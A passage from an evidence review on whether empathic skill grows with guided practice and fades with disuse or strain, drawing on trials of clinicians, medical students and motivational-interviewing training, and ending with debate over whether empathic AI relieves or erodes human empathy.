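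Barone and colleagues tested the method with 54 first-year graduate students of clinical psychology, spread over five sections of a 15-week interviewing course. All the sections used role-play. In two of them, students also wrote down what the "client" was thinking and feeling, and the student playing the client then told them the answer. They did this about 19 times on average. Near the start and end of the course, all the students watched part of a real therapy session and guessed the client's thoughts and feelings at eight or nine points. Each guess scored 0 if wrong, 1 if similar and 2 if essentially right.

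| Average score (0–2) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, with feedback | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Feelings, ordinary course | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Thoughts, with feedback | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Thoughts, ordinary course | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The students who received feedback ended up better at guessing feelings, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, but no better at guessing thoughts. This may be because the number of common emotions is limited, while a client could be thinking about almost anything.

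The ordinary course, in which students role-played therapy without finding out what the other person really felt, does not seem to have made them more accurate. They scored higher on judging feelings at the end of the semester, but Barone and colleagues suspected that the second test was easier and gave both tests to 21 other students in one sitting. Those students also scored higher on the second test, by a wider margin than the students in the ordinary course had gained over the whole semester.

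An easier test could also account for nearly all of the trained students' rise in scores, so the case for feedback rests on the gap between the groups at the end. That gap is suggestive, but Barone and colleagues assigned whole class sections to the groups rather than individual students, and each section had a different professor. The students who got feedback also had more practice at making explicit guesses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of that practice. And if each round of feedback added a little skill, students who practised more often during the course should have scored higher at the end, but they didn't.

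Two other projects have used the idea outside a standard class. Veeva's *the measurement of empathy and its efficacy in psychotherapy*, a trial record, describes a study of 16 patients that gave therapists feedback on their empathy during real treatment. It concludes that this "may be effective" in making therapists more accurate and helping patients function better, though the sample is too small to support a stronger claim. *Usability Testing of a Web-Based Empathy Training Portal* describes a web application in which two people record a conversation, label their thoughts and feelings on the video, then compare labels and discuss where the guesses went wrong. Friends could do something similar by asking "were you angry just then, or worried?", though few do it systematically.

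### Whether experience is enough

If practice alone built empathic skill, psychotherapists should become very good at it, since few people spend more time listening to other people's troubles. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues checked whether patients do better as their therapist gains experience. They used 18 years of records from a large American university's counselling centre, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Each therapist's records spanned 4.7 years on average, and almost 18 at most. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life.

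Therapy worked well, with the average patient improving by 0.94 standard deviations, but therapists did not, on average, get better with experience. Their patients' improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of experience, which Goldberg and colleagues translate into one fewer success a year among every 148 patients. The decline remained after they accounted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted and how many patients the therapist was seeing, but it is so small that it is best read as no change. About 39% of therapists got better results over time, while 61% got worse results.

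A later study by Germer and colleagues similarly found largely no association between therapists' experience and outcomes, according to FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

Therapists' empathy may still improve with practice. The questionnaire measured patients' distress, which depends on exams, money, break-ups and many other things a therapist can't control. Differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved, so a therapist could become noticeably better at listening without much effect on the scores. This may have happened in a study of 23 trainees that Goldberg and colleagues mention. The trainees got better at using helping skills and formed stronger relationships with patients, but patients' symptoms did not improve more.

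The therapists also weren't beginners. On average, they had started graduate school about five years before seeing their first patient in the records, so they may already have learned most of what they could from experience. Goldberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the results of therapists with less prior experience didn't change differently over time. Still, the study can't show what happened in anyone's first hundred conversations with a distressed person, when learning is probably fastest.

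The one sign of improvement was that patients became slightly less likely to quit after one or two sessions as their therapist gained experience. This could reflect better empathy, since someone who feels understood has a reason to come back, but an experienced therapist might also be better at explaining what therapy involves.

Goldberg and colleagues explain their result by saying that they measured the quantity of experience, not its quality. The therapists could look at their patients' questionnaire scores at any time, which is more feedback than most people get. But a therapist can't tell from a score two points worse than last week's which remark was unhelpful, or whether the patient just had a bad week. Ericsson's conditions for deliberate practice include correcting a particular mistake soon after making it and then trying again.

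Therapists do seem to improve in places that come closer to these conditions. Larsson and colleagues cite another 2016 study by Goldberg, in which therapists combined monitoring their results with consultation, feedback and purposeful training. Their results improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, which is also small but would add up to about a third of a standard deviation over ten years. Chow describes a study of 45 doctoral trainees who received an hour of individual supervision every week and two hours of group supervision every other week. Their clients' distress fell more as the trainees gained experience, with an effect of 0.31. Neither study had a randomly chosen comparison group without the extra help, and trainees have more room to improve than established therapists. But the pattern fits the idea that therapists learn more from experience when someone helps them.

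These results would surprise most therapists. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had kept developing throughout their careers. Other studies they cite found that therapists overestimate their effectiveness and often fail to recognise when a patient is getting worse. A person who feels that years of comforting friends have made them good at it could be wrong for the same reasons.

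### Whether everyday comforting counts as practice

P1 is well supported if it means only that some empathic skills improve with guided practice. The evidence is strongest for expressed empathy. There is also some evidence that practice helps people judge others' feelings more accurately, though Barone and colleagues found no evidence that it does the same for others' thoughts. The effect on perspective taking is harder to judge because most of the trials scored it together with what the trainee said.

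There is much less evidence on whether practice makes people feel more of another person's emotion. Some reviews report gains in "affective empathy", but that term doesn't always refer to sharing emotion. Ngo and colleagues use it to mean understanding other people's feelings and responding well to them, and they excluded measures of sympathy and shared emotion. The evidence on compassion comes mainly from studies of nurses, who often rated themselves. Even a large gain in test scores is weak evidence that people will be more inclined to empathize.

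When the student talks to a chatbot, the friend misses an ordinary phone call rather than a course in counselling. The worry about AI therefore depends on a stronger version of P1, that phone calls like that build empathic skill.

Everyday supportive conversations are poor practice by Ericsson's standards. The friend giving support isn't trying to improve, has no instructor and can't replay the conversation to try a better reply. The feedback is also unreliable, because people usually say "thanks, that helps" even after clumsy sympathy. A therapist can see hundreds of clients without measurable improvement, so a forty-year-old probably won't gain much skill from one more call with a friend.

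But everyday comforting provides some feedback. The student may go quiet, or say "that's not what I'm upset about". A partner or a teenage child may give blunter feedback than an instructor would. The experiment with simulated therapy sessions suggests that people read someone more accurately just from seeing more of them, so the friend may be getting better at reading the student even if he isn't getting better at reading strangers.

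Early experience is probably the most valuable. People learning to drive improve quickly in the first few months and may then drive for thirty years without getting much better. Comforting people may be similar. If so, a competent adult who misses some of these conversations would miss little new skill, but a thirteen-year-old could miss a lot. The trials can't show whether this is true, because nearly all their participants were adults who had been comforting people for years before the first test. They also don't show how much practice people need to keep a skill they already have, which could be far less than they needed to learn it.

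## Whether clinicians keep the skill after training ends

According to P2, empathic capacity declines without practice. Few people would agree to stop comforting others for a year to test this, so the closest evidence comes from studies that retested clinicians months after a course in empathy or counselling. Some of these clinicians had lost part of what they learned, but it is harder to tell whether lack of practice was the cause.

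### The British cancer doctors

Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues (2003), in *Enduring impact of communication skills training*, followed up a trial of 160 cancer doctors from 34 British centres. The researchers had randomly assigned the doctors to a three-day residential course, written feedback on their consultations, both, or neither, so half of them took the course. Doctors on the course worked in groups of three to five. Each picked a communication problem that mattered to them, tried out ways of handling it with an actor playing the patient, and went over the video with the group.

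The researchers filmed six to ten of each doctor's real consultations before the course and again three months after it. Raters then classified every remark in two of them. At three months, the trained doctors made 69% more empathic remarks than the untrained ones. They also asked more open and focused questions, and responded better when patients hinted at a worry.

A year later, the researchers filmed 74 of the 80 trained doctors again. The doctors had received no further training but had kept most of what they had learned.

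| Average per consultation, unless stated | 3 months after the course | About 15 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Focused questions | 4.79 | 4.63 |
| Leading questions (undesirable) | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| Patients' hints that got an appropriate response | 58% | 54% |
| Summaries of information for the patient | 1.76 | 2.43 |
| Interruptions, total for all consultations | 32 | 6 |
| Spoken expressions of empathy | 3.22 | 1.49 |

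The doctors even improved at summarising and at not interrupting, but their spoken expressions of empathy fell by 54%, far too much to put down to chance. Easier patients don't seem to explain the drop either. Patients at the two points were similar in age, type and stage of cancer, and psychological distress, and the average consultation lasted about 12 minutes both times.

The size of the fall suggests that something other than forgetting contributed to it. At three months, trained doctors made 3.22 empathic remarks per consultation. If that was 69% more than untrained doctors made, untrained doctors made about 1.9. Had the training simply worn off, the trained doctors should have returned to about 1.9, but they fell to 1.49. This comparison is rough because the 69% comes from a statistical model, not from dividing one average by another.

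A control group might have revealed the cause of the decline, but the researchers offered the course to the untrained doctors after the three-month filming, which left no comparison group for the last stage. Perhaps clinics had become busier and cancer doctors across Britain were making fewer sympathetic remarks. Perhaps the raters had become stricter about what counted as empathy. They didn't know the doctors' earlier scores, which protects against some kinds of bias but not against a gradual change in standards.

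Fallowfield and colleagues were disappointed by the result and went back to the videos of the doctors whose counts had fallen most. They saw that some doctors who used to interrupt when a patient became emotional now nodded, changed their expression or touched the patient instead. The scoring system mostly doesn't count these responses. If this explains the lower counts, the doctors had changed how they expressed empathy, and a crying patient may well prefer a touch on the arm to a spoken response.

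The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers re-watched only the doctors with the largest declines, knew what they were trying to explain, and reported no count of nods or touches at either stage. Interruptions were also rare to begin with. Across the roughly 150 consultations the raters scored at each stage, the doctors made 26 fewer interruptions and about 250 fewer empathic remarks. Nods that replaced interruptions therefore can't explain most of the drop in empathic remarks, though other nods may have replaced the remarks directly.

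These films also recorded what doctors did on an ordinary day, which may be less than they could do. A doctor who was as good as ever at comforting people, but now did it only at the worst moments, would have scored lower. The doctors still responded to most of their patients' hints, which suggests that they hadn't stopped noticing distress. So they may have become less inclined to show empathy while remaining about as able to. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the doctors to be as empathic as they could, then score them.

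### Counselling skill scored from recordings

Researchers have followed up many more courses in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are considering a change, such as drinking less. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* (Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a collaborative approach that draws out clients' own motivation. A counsellor might ask a heavy drinker how he would like to spend his evenings and reflect his answer back to him, rather than tell him to cut down.

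Raters score the skill by listening to a recorded session. They give it several overall marks, including one for empathy, based on how well the counsellor understands the client's perspective or how hard they try to. They also classify the counsellor's remarks. Suppose a client says, "My wife counts my drinks." The reply "She's keeping track" is a simple reflection, because it adds almost nothing. "You feel watched in your own home" is a complex reflection, because it adds meaning the client hadn't put into words. Confronting clients or advising them without permission lowers the score.

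The recordings are scored only partly on empathy, and a kind counsellor can lose marks for asking too many yes-or-no questions. But they are much better evidence than clinicians' opinions of themselves. In one trial, clinicians who agreed more strongly with "I am a good listener" used a slightly smaller share of complex reflections.

*A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, Yahne and colleagues, 2004) is the trial later researchers cite most readily for the claim that the skill fades. It involved 140 American professionals who treated addiction, all of whom received a manual and training videos. One group then attended a two-day workshop and got nothing more for eight months. Three other groups attended the workshop and also received written feedback on their recordings, up to six half-hour coaching calls, or both. A fifth group had only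 the manual and videos while it waited for its workshop.

The workshop-only group's average mark for overall style rose from 3.29 out of 7 before the workshop to 4.57 the day after. Four months later it had fallen to 4.14, about the same as the 4.13 of the group still waiting for its workshop. The groups that received feedback, coaching or both averaged above 5, the standard researchers had set for counsellors in a clinical trial.

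Clinicians who received only the workshop averaged 4.14 four months later, well above their baseline of 3.29, although Miller and colleagues conclude that their gains had "returned to baseline levels" by then. At eight months, still with no further training, their average was 4.58, as high as on the day after the workshop.

Miller and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the four workshop groups when they compared them on six measures together at four months. Only 14 of the 24 people in the workshop-only group sent in a usable recording at four months, and 12 did at eight months, so the dip and recovery could partly reflect who responded each time. Everyone interviewed an actor the day after the workshop, but the later recordings were of sessions with real clients. Miller and colleagues noticed that the actors tended to follow the same script whatever the clinician said, so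 the two kinds of session may not be equally difficult.

The clinicians chose which of their sessions to submit, so the recordings probably show them at their best. The trial is therefore better evidence of what clinicians could do than the films of the cancer doctors, but worse evidence of what clients usually got.

### How much goes without coaching

A meta-analysis gives a steadier estimate than any one of these trials. *Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) pooled 21 studies of 987 people who worked in addiction treatment, health care or the justice system. Training raised their motivational interviewing scores by 0.76 standard deviations. In groups that received no coaching or feedback afterwards, scores were 0.35 standard deviations below their post-training level at three months and 0.30 below it at six. On these figures, those groups lost roughly two-fifths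 of their gain, and the loss had already happened by three months.

Skill barely changed in groups that did receive coaching or feedback, with changes of 0.04 and 0.03. Schwalbe and colleagues estimate that three or four sessions over six months, totaling at least five hours, were enough to keep the average trainee's skill steady.

The estimate of skill loss comes from only five groups at three months and four at six months, and they were not all the same groups. The coached and uncoached groups also mostly come from different studies, whose trainees and workplaces differed in other ways. Within the coached studies, scores rose a little where most trainees kept attending their coaching sessions and fell where many dropped out. Coaching may have caused this difference, but trainees who keep attending are probably also keener to use what they learned.

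Clinicians vary in how well they keep the skill after training. *An evaluation of workshop training in motivational interviewing* found that addiction and mental health clinicians' average scores had slipped two months after the workshop but were still above their pre-workshop levels on several measures. More than 40% of the clinicians had continued to improve, which suggests that skill doesn't simply fade after a course.

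Skill declined even less in a large Swedish trial. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, studied nurses, social workers, physiotherapists, doctors and others who took short courses run by five county councils. The researchers randomly assigned them to the course alone or to the course plus six monthly sessions of telephone supervision. Everyone talked to an actor by phone for 20 minutes before the course, just after it and six months later, so unlike Miller and colleagues, the researchers compared the same kind of conversation each time.

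Clinicians who took only the course kept their gain in empathy after it ended. Their average score on a five-point scale rose from 2.67 before the course to 3.30 just after it, and was 3.40 six months later. The supervised group improved more, from 2.71 to 3.52 and then to 3.70.

The unsupervised group's empathy, the mark that matters most for P2, held up, but some of their other skills slipped. Complex reflections fell from 50% of their reflections to 44%, slightly below where they had started, and they made a few more remarks that the method discourages. The share who met the beginner's standard on the overall marks fell from 48% to 40%.

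These trainees may have been unusually keen, since only 174 of the 1,165 invited agreed to take part, and more than a quarter of those dropped out. Keen trainees might have kept practising on their own. The raters also knew which group each person was in, and some had supervised people whose recordings they scored. This could have inflated the supervised group's scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why the other group's empathy scores held steady.

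Ordinary fluctuations in skill can also be mistaken for decay. Forsberg and colleagues followed three counsellors at a Swedish stop-smoking helpline for two and a half years, scoring three sessions from each at 11 points in time. The counsellors received 84 hours of group supervision over that period. Their average skill rose, but each person's scores fluctuated, and one counsellor took almost two years to reach the beginner's standard for empathy. If scores can vary that much during supervision, a lower score on one or two recordings a year later is weak evidence of lost skill. The Swedish county trial used one recording per person at each stage, and the trial of cancer doctors used two.

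Together, the motivational interviewing studies suggest that clinicians lose between none and about two-fifths of their gains after six months without coaching.

### What a control group can reveal

A trial in Ethiopia shows that following only the people who took a course can be misleading. Hurissa, Koricha and Dadi (2023), in *Effect of empathy training on the empathy level of healthcare providers*, studied 62 staff at five centres that treat obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that often leaves women incontinent. Half took a three-day course with videos, role-play and storytelling about patients they had met. All 62 rated their own empathy on a 20-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 140.

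| | Before | 1 week after | 1 month after | 3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 101.13 | 112.65 | 109.01 | 106.28 |
| Untrained staff | 102.10 | 102.85 | 100.52 | 96.58 |
| Difference | −0.97 | 9.80 | 8.49 | 9.70 |
| Reported effect size | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Judging by the first row alone, the course's effect seems to have faded quickly. Trained staff had gained about 11.5 points after a week but had lost 6.4 of them, more than half, by three months. Hurissa and colleagues interpret the trend this way and recommend continued training to sustain the effect.

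The second row makes that reading doubtful. Between the first week and the third month, scores fell by 6.3 points among staff who had never taken the course, almost exactly as much as among those who had. Something seems to have lowered everyone's scores, perhaps a hard few months at work or people growing tired of answering the same 20 questions for the fourth time. The advantage of having taken the course was practically the same at three months as at one week.

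The difference between the groups hardly changed, so the larger effect size at three months doesn't mean the benefit grew either. People's scores were closer together by then, so almost the same difference amounted to more standard deviations.

The trial is weak evidence about empathy because the staff rated themselves. The researchers also randomised only two clusters, one of two centres and one of three, so a change of manager or a rush of patients at one large centre could have shifted a whole group's average. The arithmetic still matters for the cancer doctors, because Fallowfield and colleagues were unable to keep their untrained group. If they had kept it, they might have found that untrained doctors' empathic remarks also fell by half. They might equally have found no change, which would have made the case for real loss much stronger.

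### How other skills decay

For more than a century, researchers have studied how people lose other skills, mostly because armies and hospitals teach people skills they may not need for years. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews this work, including an influential 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues.

Arthur and colleagues found that skill loss grows with time. People tested within a day of training had lost essentially nothing, while those tested after more than a year without using the skill had lost 1.40 standard deviations. The second figure rests on very little data, since only 2% of their results covered more than a year and about half covered a week or less. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, limited to skills that matter at work, found a smaller loss of 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months.

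The newest estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pooled 457 reports on skills with a physical component. When people didn't use a skill, their accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and they lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months. They took about 13 months to lose half of their gain in speed.

In the 1998 meta-analysis, people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and much more when researchers scored accuracy than when they scored speed (1.02 against 0.33). Comforting a friend is mainly a mental task, and saying the right thing matters more than saying it fast, so these results suggest that the skill might fade relatively quickly.

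Studies disagree about whether people lose more skill on tasks that follow a fixed sequence, such as taking a rifle apart, or on tasks that require constant adjustment, such as keeping a moving target in view. Conversation is much more like the second kind. Arthur and colleagues found greater loss on tasks of constant adjustment, while Wang and colleagues found less. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their result was an accident, because most of their constant-adjustment tasks were also mental ones.

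These findings don't transfer easily to empathy. The mental tasks in the 1998 analysis included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with working out why a friend has gone quiet. Tatel excluded skills whose only output is speech, so his figures leave out most of what people do when they comfort someone.

The people in these studies had also usually learned the skill recently, often in a few hours or days, whereas a forty-year-old has been comforting people since childhood. Continuing to practise a skill well after becoming competent may slow its loss. One meta-analysis that Tatel cites found a moderate benefit from this extra practice. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of one, but most of the studies they reviewed didn't record how much extra practice people had done. If the benefit is real, a lifelong skill should fade more slowly than these figures suggest.

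Most of the research also concerns people who stop using a skill altogether. The student who now confides in a chatbot may still console a sister after a break-up or a colleague after a bad meeting. Tatel cites several studies in which occasional practice reduced the loss, and a few in which just rehearsing the task mentally helped. The argument about AI therefore requires empathy to decline even when people only practise somewhat less.

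A skill that has faded may not be gone. In some of the earliest experiments, psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and tested themselves again. One tried typing again after 25 years and once more after 50, when he was over eighty. Participants typically did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Someone who is out of practice at comforting people might similarly be clumsy at first but get much better after a few tries.

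### The clinicians kept seeing patients

The biggest problem with using these follow-ups to support P2 is that the clinicians never stopped working. To join the trial by Miller and colleagues, people had to be seeing at least five clients with addictions every week. The cancer doctors' last recorded consultations were with real patients in their own clinics, and many of those patients must have been frightened. All of these clinicians had to do without an instructor, but they still had far more chances to practise empathy than most people ever get.

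So their scores didn't fall for lack of contact with people in distress. A more likely reason is that they drifted back to old habits. In the trial by Miller and colleagues, the workshops mainly reduced the remarks that motivational interviewing discourages, such as confronting the client, and didn't reliably increase the ones it encourages. A counsellor who starts confronting people again has stopped restraining an old habit, which is different from losing an ability.

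It also matters how far the scores fell, because P2 requires people to drop below the level of skill that ordinary life had given them. For these clinicians, that was the skill they had before the courses, from their upbringing, friendships and work. The uncoached groups in the American and Swedish trials slipped back towards that level on some measures, but their overall marks stayed above it. The cancer doctors might have fallen below it, if the estimate of 1.9 remarks for an untrained doctor is about right, but that is hard to establish without a control group or scores for nods.

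A defender of P2 could still find these studies worrying. Professionals who had volunteered to learn a way of talking to people often lost some of that skill within months, even though they talked to people all day. If daily conversation isn't enough to preserve a new skill, people who have fewer conversations might lose it faster. This argument is most persuasive for young people, whose skills are also fairly new. It is still a guess, because none of these studies compared clinicians who kept seeing patients with clinicians who stopped.

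That comparison would be possible, since doctors do take time away from patients. Tatel describes a study in which trainee doctors returning from research posts and their supervisors both felt that the trainees' complex technical skills, such as surgery, had suffered. A similar study could score doctors' empathy with an actor before they left and after they came back. Two of the 80 trained doctors in the trial of cancer doctors would have been suitable. By the last round of filming, they had moved to research laboratories and no longer saw patients, so the researchers left them out.

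## Empathy that falls under strain rather than disuse

The British cancer doctors made fewer empathic remarks a year after their course, although they had spent that year with frightened patients. Perhaps the work itself wore them down. Researchers attribute erosion under strain, in which empathy falls while a person is using it constantly, to overload, distress or workplace culture.

If a nurse has become curt with patients because she is out of practice, software that answers their messages for her will probably make her worse, but if she is exhausted, it might give her the energy to be kind again.

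### The third year of medical school

The best-known evidence that empathy erodes comes from medical students. For *The devil is in the third year*, Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009) gave an empathy questionnaire to 456 students at Jefferson Medical College when they arrived and again at the end of each year. Scores barely changed in the first two years, fell by the end of the third, and stayed down until graduation. The pattern was similar in men and women, and in the 121 students whose answers the researchers could match across all five rounds.

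Disuse can't easily explain this fall in empathy. The curriculum shifts towards patient care in the third year, so students were meeting more people in distress than before.

The questionnaire, the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, has 20 statements that students rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 20 and 140. It mainly measures attitudes to empathy in patient care, so a student who decides on the ward that a surgeon's first job is to operate well could lose points without becoming worse at comforting patients.

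### How large the fall is

*Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Colliver, Conlee and colleagues, 2010) re-examined 11 studies of medical students and newly qualified doctors from 2000 to 2008. The researchers thought total scores made small changes look large, so they converted the totals back into the average answer per question. Between the first and last year of training, that average fell by about 0.2 points on five-, seven- or nine-point scales. Changes in individual studies ranged from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 0.5.

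They also suspected that some of this fall came from changes in who answered. Response rates dropped by about 26 percentage points between the first and last year in the four studies that reported them by year. The true fall was larger than it looked if burned-out students stopped answering, but smaller if the most empathic students stopped because they saw no point in repeating themselves.

Colliver and colleagues make a good point about response rates, but I think they are too quick to call the fall trivial. A fall of 0.2 points per question on the Jefferson scale adds up to 4 points in total. Students' totals typically have a standard deviation of about 11.5, so 4 points is roughly a third of a standard deviation. That is about what empathy courses for doctors add when the control group takes an unrelated course.

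Researchers have since disagreed about whether empathy falls at all. In 2019, Spatoula, Panagopoulou and Montgomery pooled 12 studies of 4,906 students and found that scores changed by 0.49 standard deviations during medical school. The change was 0.83 in studies that used the Jefferson scale but 0.10, which could easily be zero, in studies that used other scales. In *Comment on: Does empathy change during undergraduate medical education?* (2020), Costa, Carvalho-Filho and colleagues objected that the analysis mixed data from nine countries and from five questionnaires built on different ideas of empathy.

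*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Empathy Changes In Medical Students* avoided that problem by including only studies that used the Jefferson scale. Across 39 papers from 2009 to 2019, it found no overall change. Scores fell by 1.13 points among American students and rose by 0.38 elsewhere, though the rise was not statistically significant. These small changes are hard to reconcile with Spatoula and colleagues' figure of 0.83 standard deviations, which would be nearly 10 points. I trust the 39-paper review more because it covers more papers.

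Results from single studies vary just as much. *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?* (Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues, 2024) found slightly lower empathy scores among students in the clinical years at Leicester medical school in Britain. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* followed 336 students from their second year to their fifth and found that their empathy rose. *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that empathy fell steeply among students at Fudan University in Shanghai.

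| Source | Comparison | Change in Jefferson score | Approximate standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Empathy Changes In Medical Students* | During medical school, US | −1.13 | −0.1 |
| The same meta-analysis | During medical school, other countries | +0.38 | 0.0 |
| Keshtkar and colleagues | Pre-clinical and clinical students | −1.82 | −0.2 |
| *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* | Second to fifth year | +2.85 | +0.2 |
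| Li and colleagues | First to fifth year, adjusted for age and other factors | −11.57 | −1.0 |

Much of the alarming Chinese figure may come from the adjustment for age, which in effect compares fifth-year students with first-year students of the same age. The model also estimates that students score 5.65 points higher at 20 to 22 than at 19 or under, and 12.27 points higher at 23 to 25. Students get older during the course, so for someone who starts at 18 and is 22 in the fifth year, the year and age estimates combine to a fall of about 6 points. For someone who has turned 23 by then, they cancel out. The analysis also covers only the 104 students who answered more than once.

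Li and colleagues do give one good reason to think the decline is real. Of the roughly 60 earlier studies they count, 27 found a fall in empathy, 20 found no change and 13 found a rise. But of the 13 studies that followed the same students over time, 10 found a fall. Studies that compare different students in different years can miss a decline if the classes differed to begin with.

Newer follow-up studies have mostly found no such decline. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise over six years at a Spanish medical school that had added workshops to its clinical rotations. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* assessed 493 students from six year groups at an American school where students meet patients early and throughout the course. Their scores were either higher at the end than at the start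 or no different. If contact with suffering were enough to erode empathy, these students should have been among the worst affected.

### What tests and recordings add

A few studies went beyond students' ratings of themselves.

*Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* covers 1,667 students at the University of Lausanne between 2021 and 2023. Their Jefferson empathy scores rose until the fourth year of a six-year course and then levelled off, around the time clinical work began. Between the second year and the fifth, the students also got steadily better at naming the emotions actors showed in 42 short clips. Some may have improved because they became familiar with the test, which they could take up to four times, but nothing suggests that they were getting worse.

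The Lausanne paper also describes a study by Smith and colleagues in which students' scores fell on the Jefferson scale but rose on another empathy questionnaire. The students also got better at recognising emotions. These results look more like a change in attitudes to medical practice than a general loss of empathic capacity.

Trainees may express less empathy to patients even when their empathy scores hold steady. In *What impact does postgraduate clinical training have on empathy*, Yoshida, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) filmed 64 newly qualified Japanese dentists interviewing an actor at the start and end of a year of clinical training. The dentists' Jefferson scores barely changed (107.73 and 108.34), but their emotional remarks, such as expressions of empathy or reassurance, fell from 2.47 per interview to 1.14. The actors' overall ratings also hardly changed, though they felt that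 the dentists understood their worries less well.

This looks like erosion despite constant practice, but the actors' own emotional remarks also fell by half, from 1.23 to 0.63. The actors played a patient with a sore tongue the first time and one with a swollen cheek the second. Both times, the dentists made about two emotional remarks for each one from the patient. Perhaps the second case gave the dentists less to respond to, or perhaps brisker dentists discouraged the actors from expressing worry.

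### Overload, self-protection and bad examples

Howick, Dudko and colleagues (2023), in *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, reviewed qualitative studies of the possible causes of this change. According to the University of Leicester's *Uncovering the "hidden curriculum" that drains medical students' empathy*, the researchers blamed stressful workloads, hospital culture, poor role models and too much focus on the biology of disease. Students adapted by becoming cynical and emotionally distant.

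These causes need different remedies. A student who has six patients to see before lunch may have no attention to spare for their feelings, and a lighter workload would help. That would help much less if the student is copying a brusque senior doctor. A student who keeps patients at a distance because their suffering is too painful may need someone to talk to.

Most of the evidence concerns burnout, which *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students* defines as emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation and a reduced sense of accomplishment. *The impact of empathy on medical students* describes an American study of 1,098 students in which those with more burnout had lower empathy scores. This link could be partly circular, because depersonalisation means becoming detached from patients and treating them impersonally, and people who report that are almost bound to report less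 empathy too.

*The association between burnout and empathy in intern medical doctors* sorted 95 interns at a South African hospital into four groups. The ten who were engaged with their work had a median Jefferson empathy score of 120.5. The other three groups, who were mainly exhausted, mainly felt ineffective, or had full burnout, each had a median of 103. If exhaustion were the main cause, the interns who mainly felt ineffective should have scored higher than the exhausted ones. Feeling ineffective therefore seems to matter as much as exhaustion, though the groups are small and a single survey can't show whether burnout or low empathy came first.

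The best test of cause and effect is *Empathy, mental health, and burnout during medical school* (Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,852 Lausanne students from 2021 to 2024. Changes in a student's burnout in one year did not predict changes in their empathy the next, nor did changes in empathy predict later changes in burnout. Students who understood others' feelings better tended to have less burnout at the time, while those who shared others' feelings more strongly tended to have more.

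This seriously weakens the claim that burnout causes lasting erosion of empathy. Burnout could still have a short-lived effect, since a student might be cold towards patients during an awful month and recover before the next questionnaire. Lausanne students also showed no overall decline in empathy, so burnout might do more damage at harsher schools.

Evidence on role models and support is thinner. *Humanism at heart* evaluated a programme in which 209 American students blogged about their clinical work, talked through upsetting events and discussed fiction and film. Their empathy scores did not fall significantly during the third year, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they would have fallen without the programme.

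### Whether AI relief could protect empathy

If overload does erode empathy, AI that takes some of the load could preserve it. This is the reverse of the prediction from disuse.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, acknowledge serious pitfalls but argue that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. They add that AI can simulate empathy without some of the biases that affect people. In other work, Inzlicht, Ovsyannikova and colleagues write that health workers may hold back some of their empathy to avoid burnout, manage their own distress or have enough left for every patient. Staff shortages add to the strain on those who remain. If AI met some of the demand for empathy, these workers might not have to ration theirs so strictly.

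The argument depends on what AI takes over. A nurse who no longer has to type notes loses no practice at comforting people. If software answers her patients' messages, she saves effort but also loses practice, and these have opposite effects on her empathy. She might even end up more strained if the software handles the easy messages, including the grateful ones, and leaves her with patients who are angry or dying.

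*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that empathic AI will stop people from both seeking and giving empathy. Like Inzlicht, it accepts that asking another person for empathy is often an imposition, but it disagrees about what people will do with the effort they save. A rested nurse might put that effort into her patients, or she might get used to not making it.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) raises a separate objection. When someone offers genuine empathy, the recipient learns how close the two of them are and whether that person is likely to be there in future. The recipient learns less when the empathy takes little effort or is outsourced. On this view, even if AI-written comfort left the nurse's abilities intact, her patients would lose some of this information.

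*Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 qualitative studies with 238 clinicians. Some clinicians feared that AI would remove human connection from their work, while others thought that its help could make them more empathic. These views are mostly expectations, and some of the studies predate modern chatbots by a decade or more.

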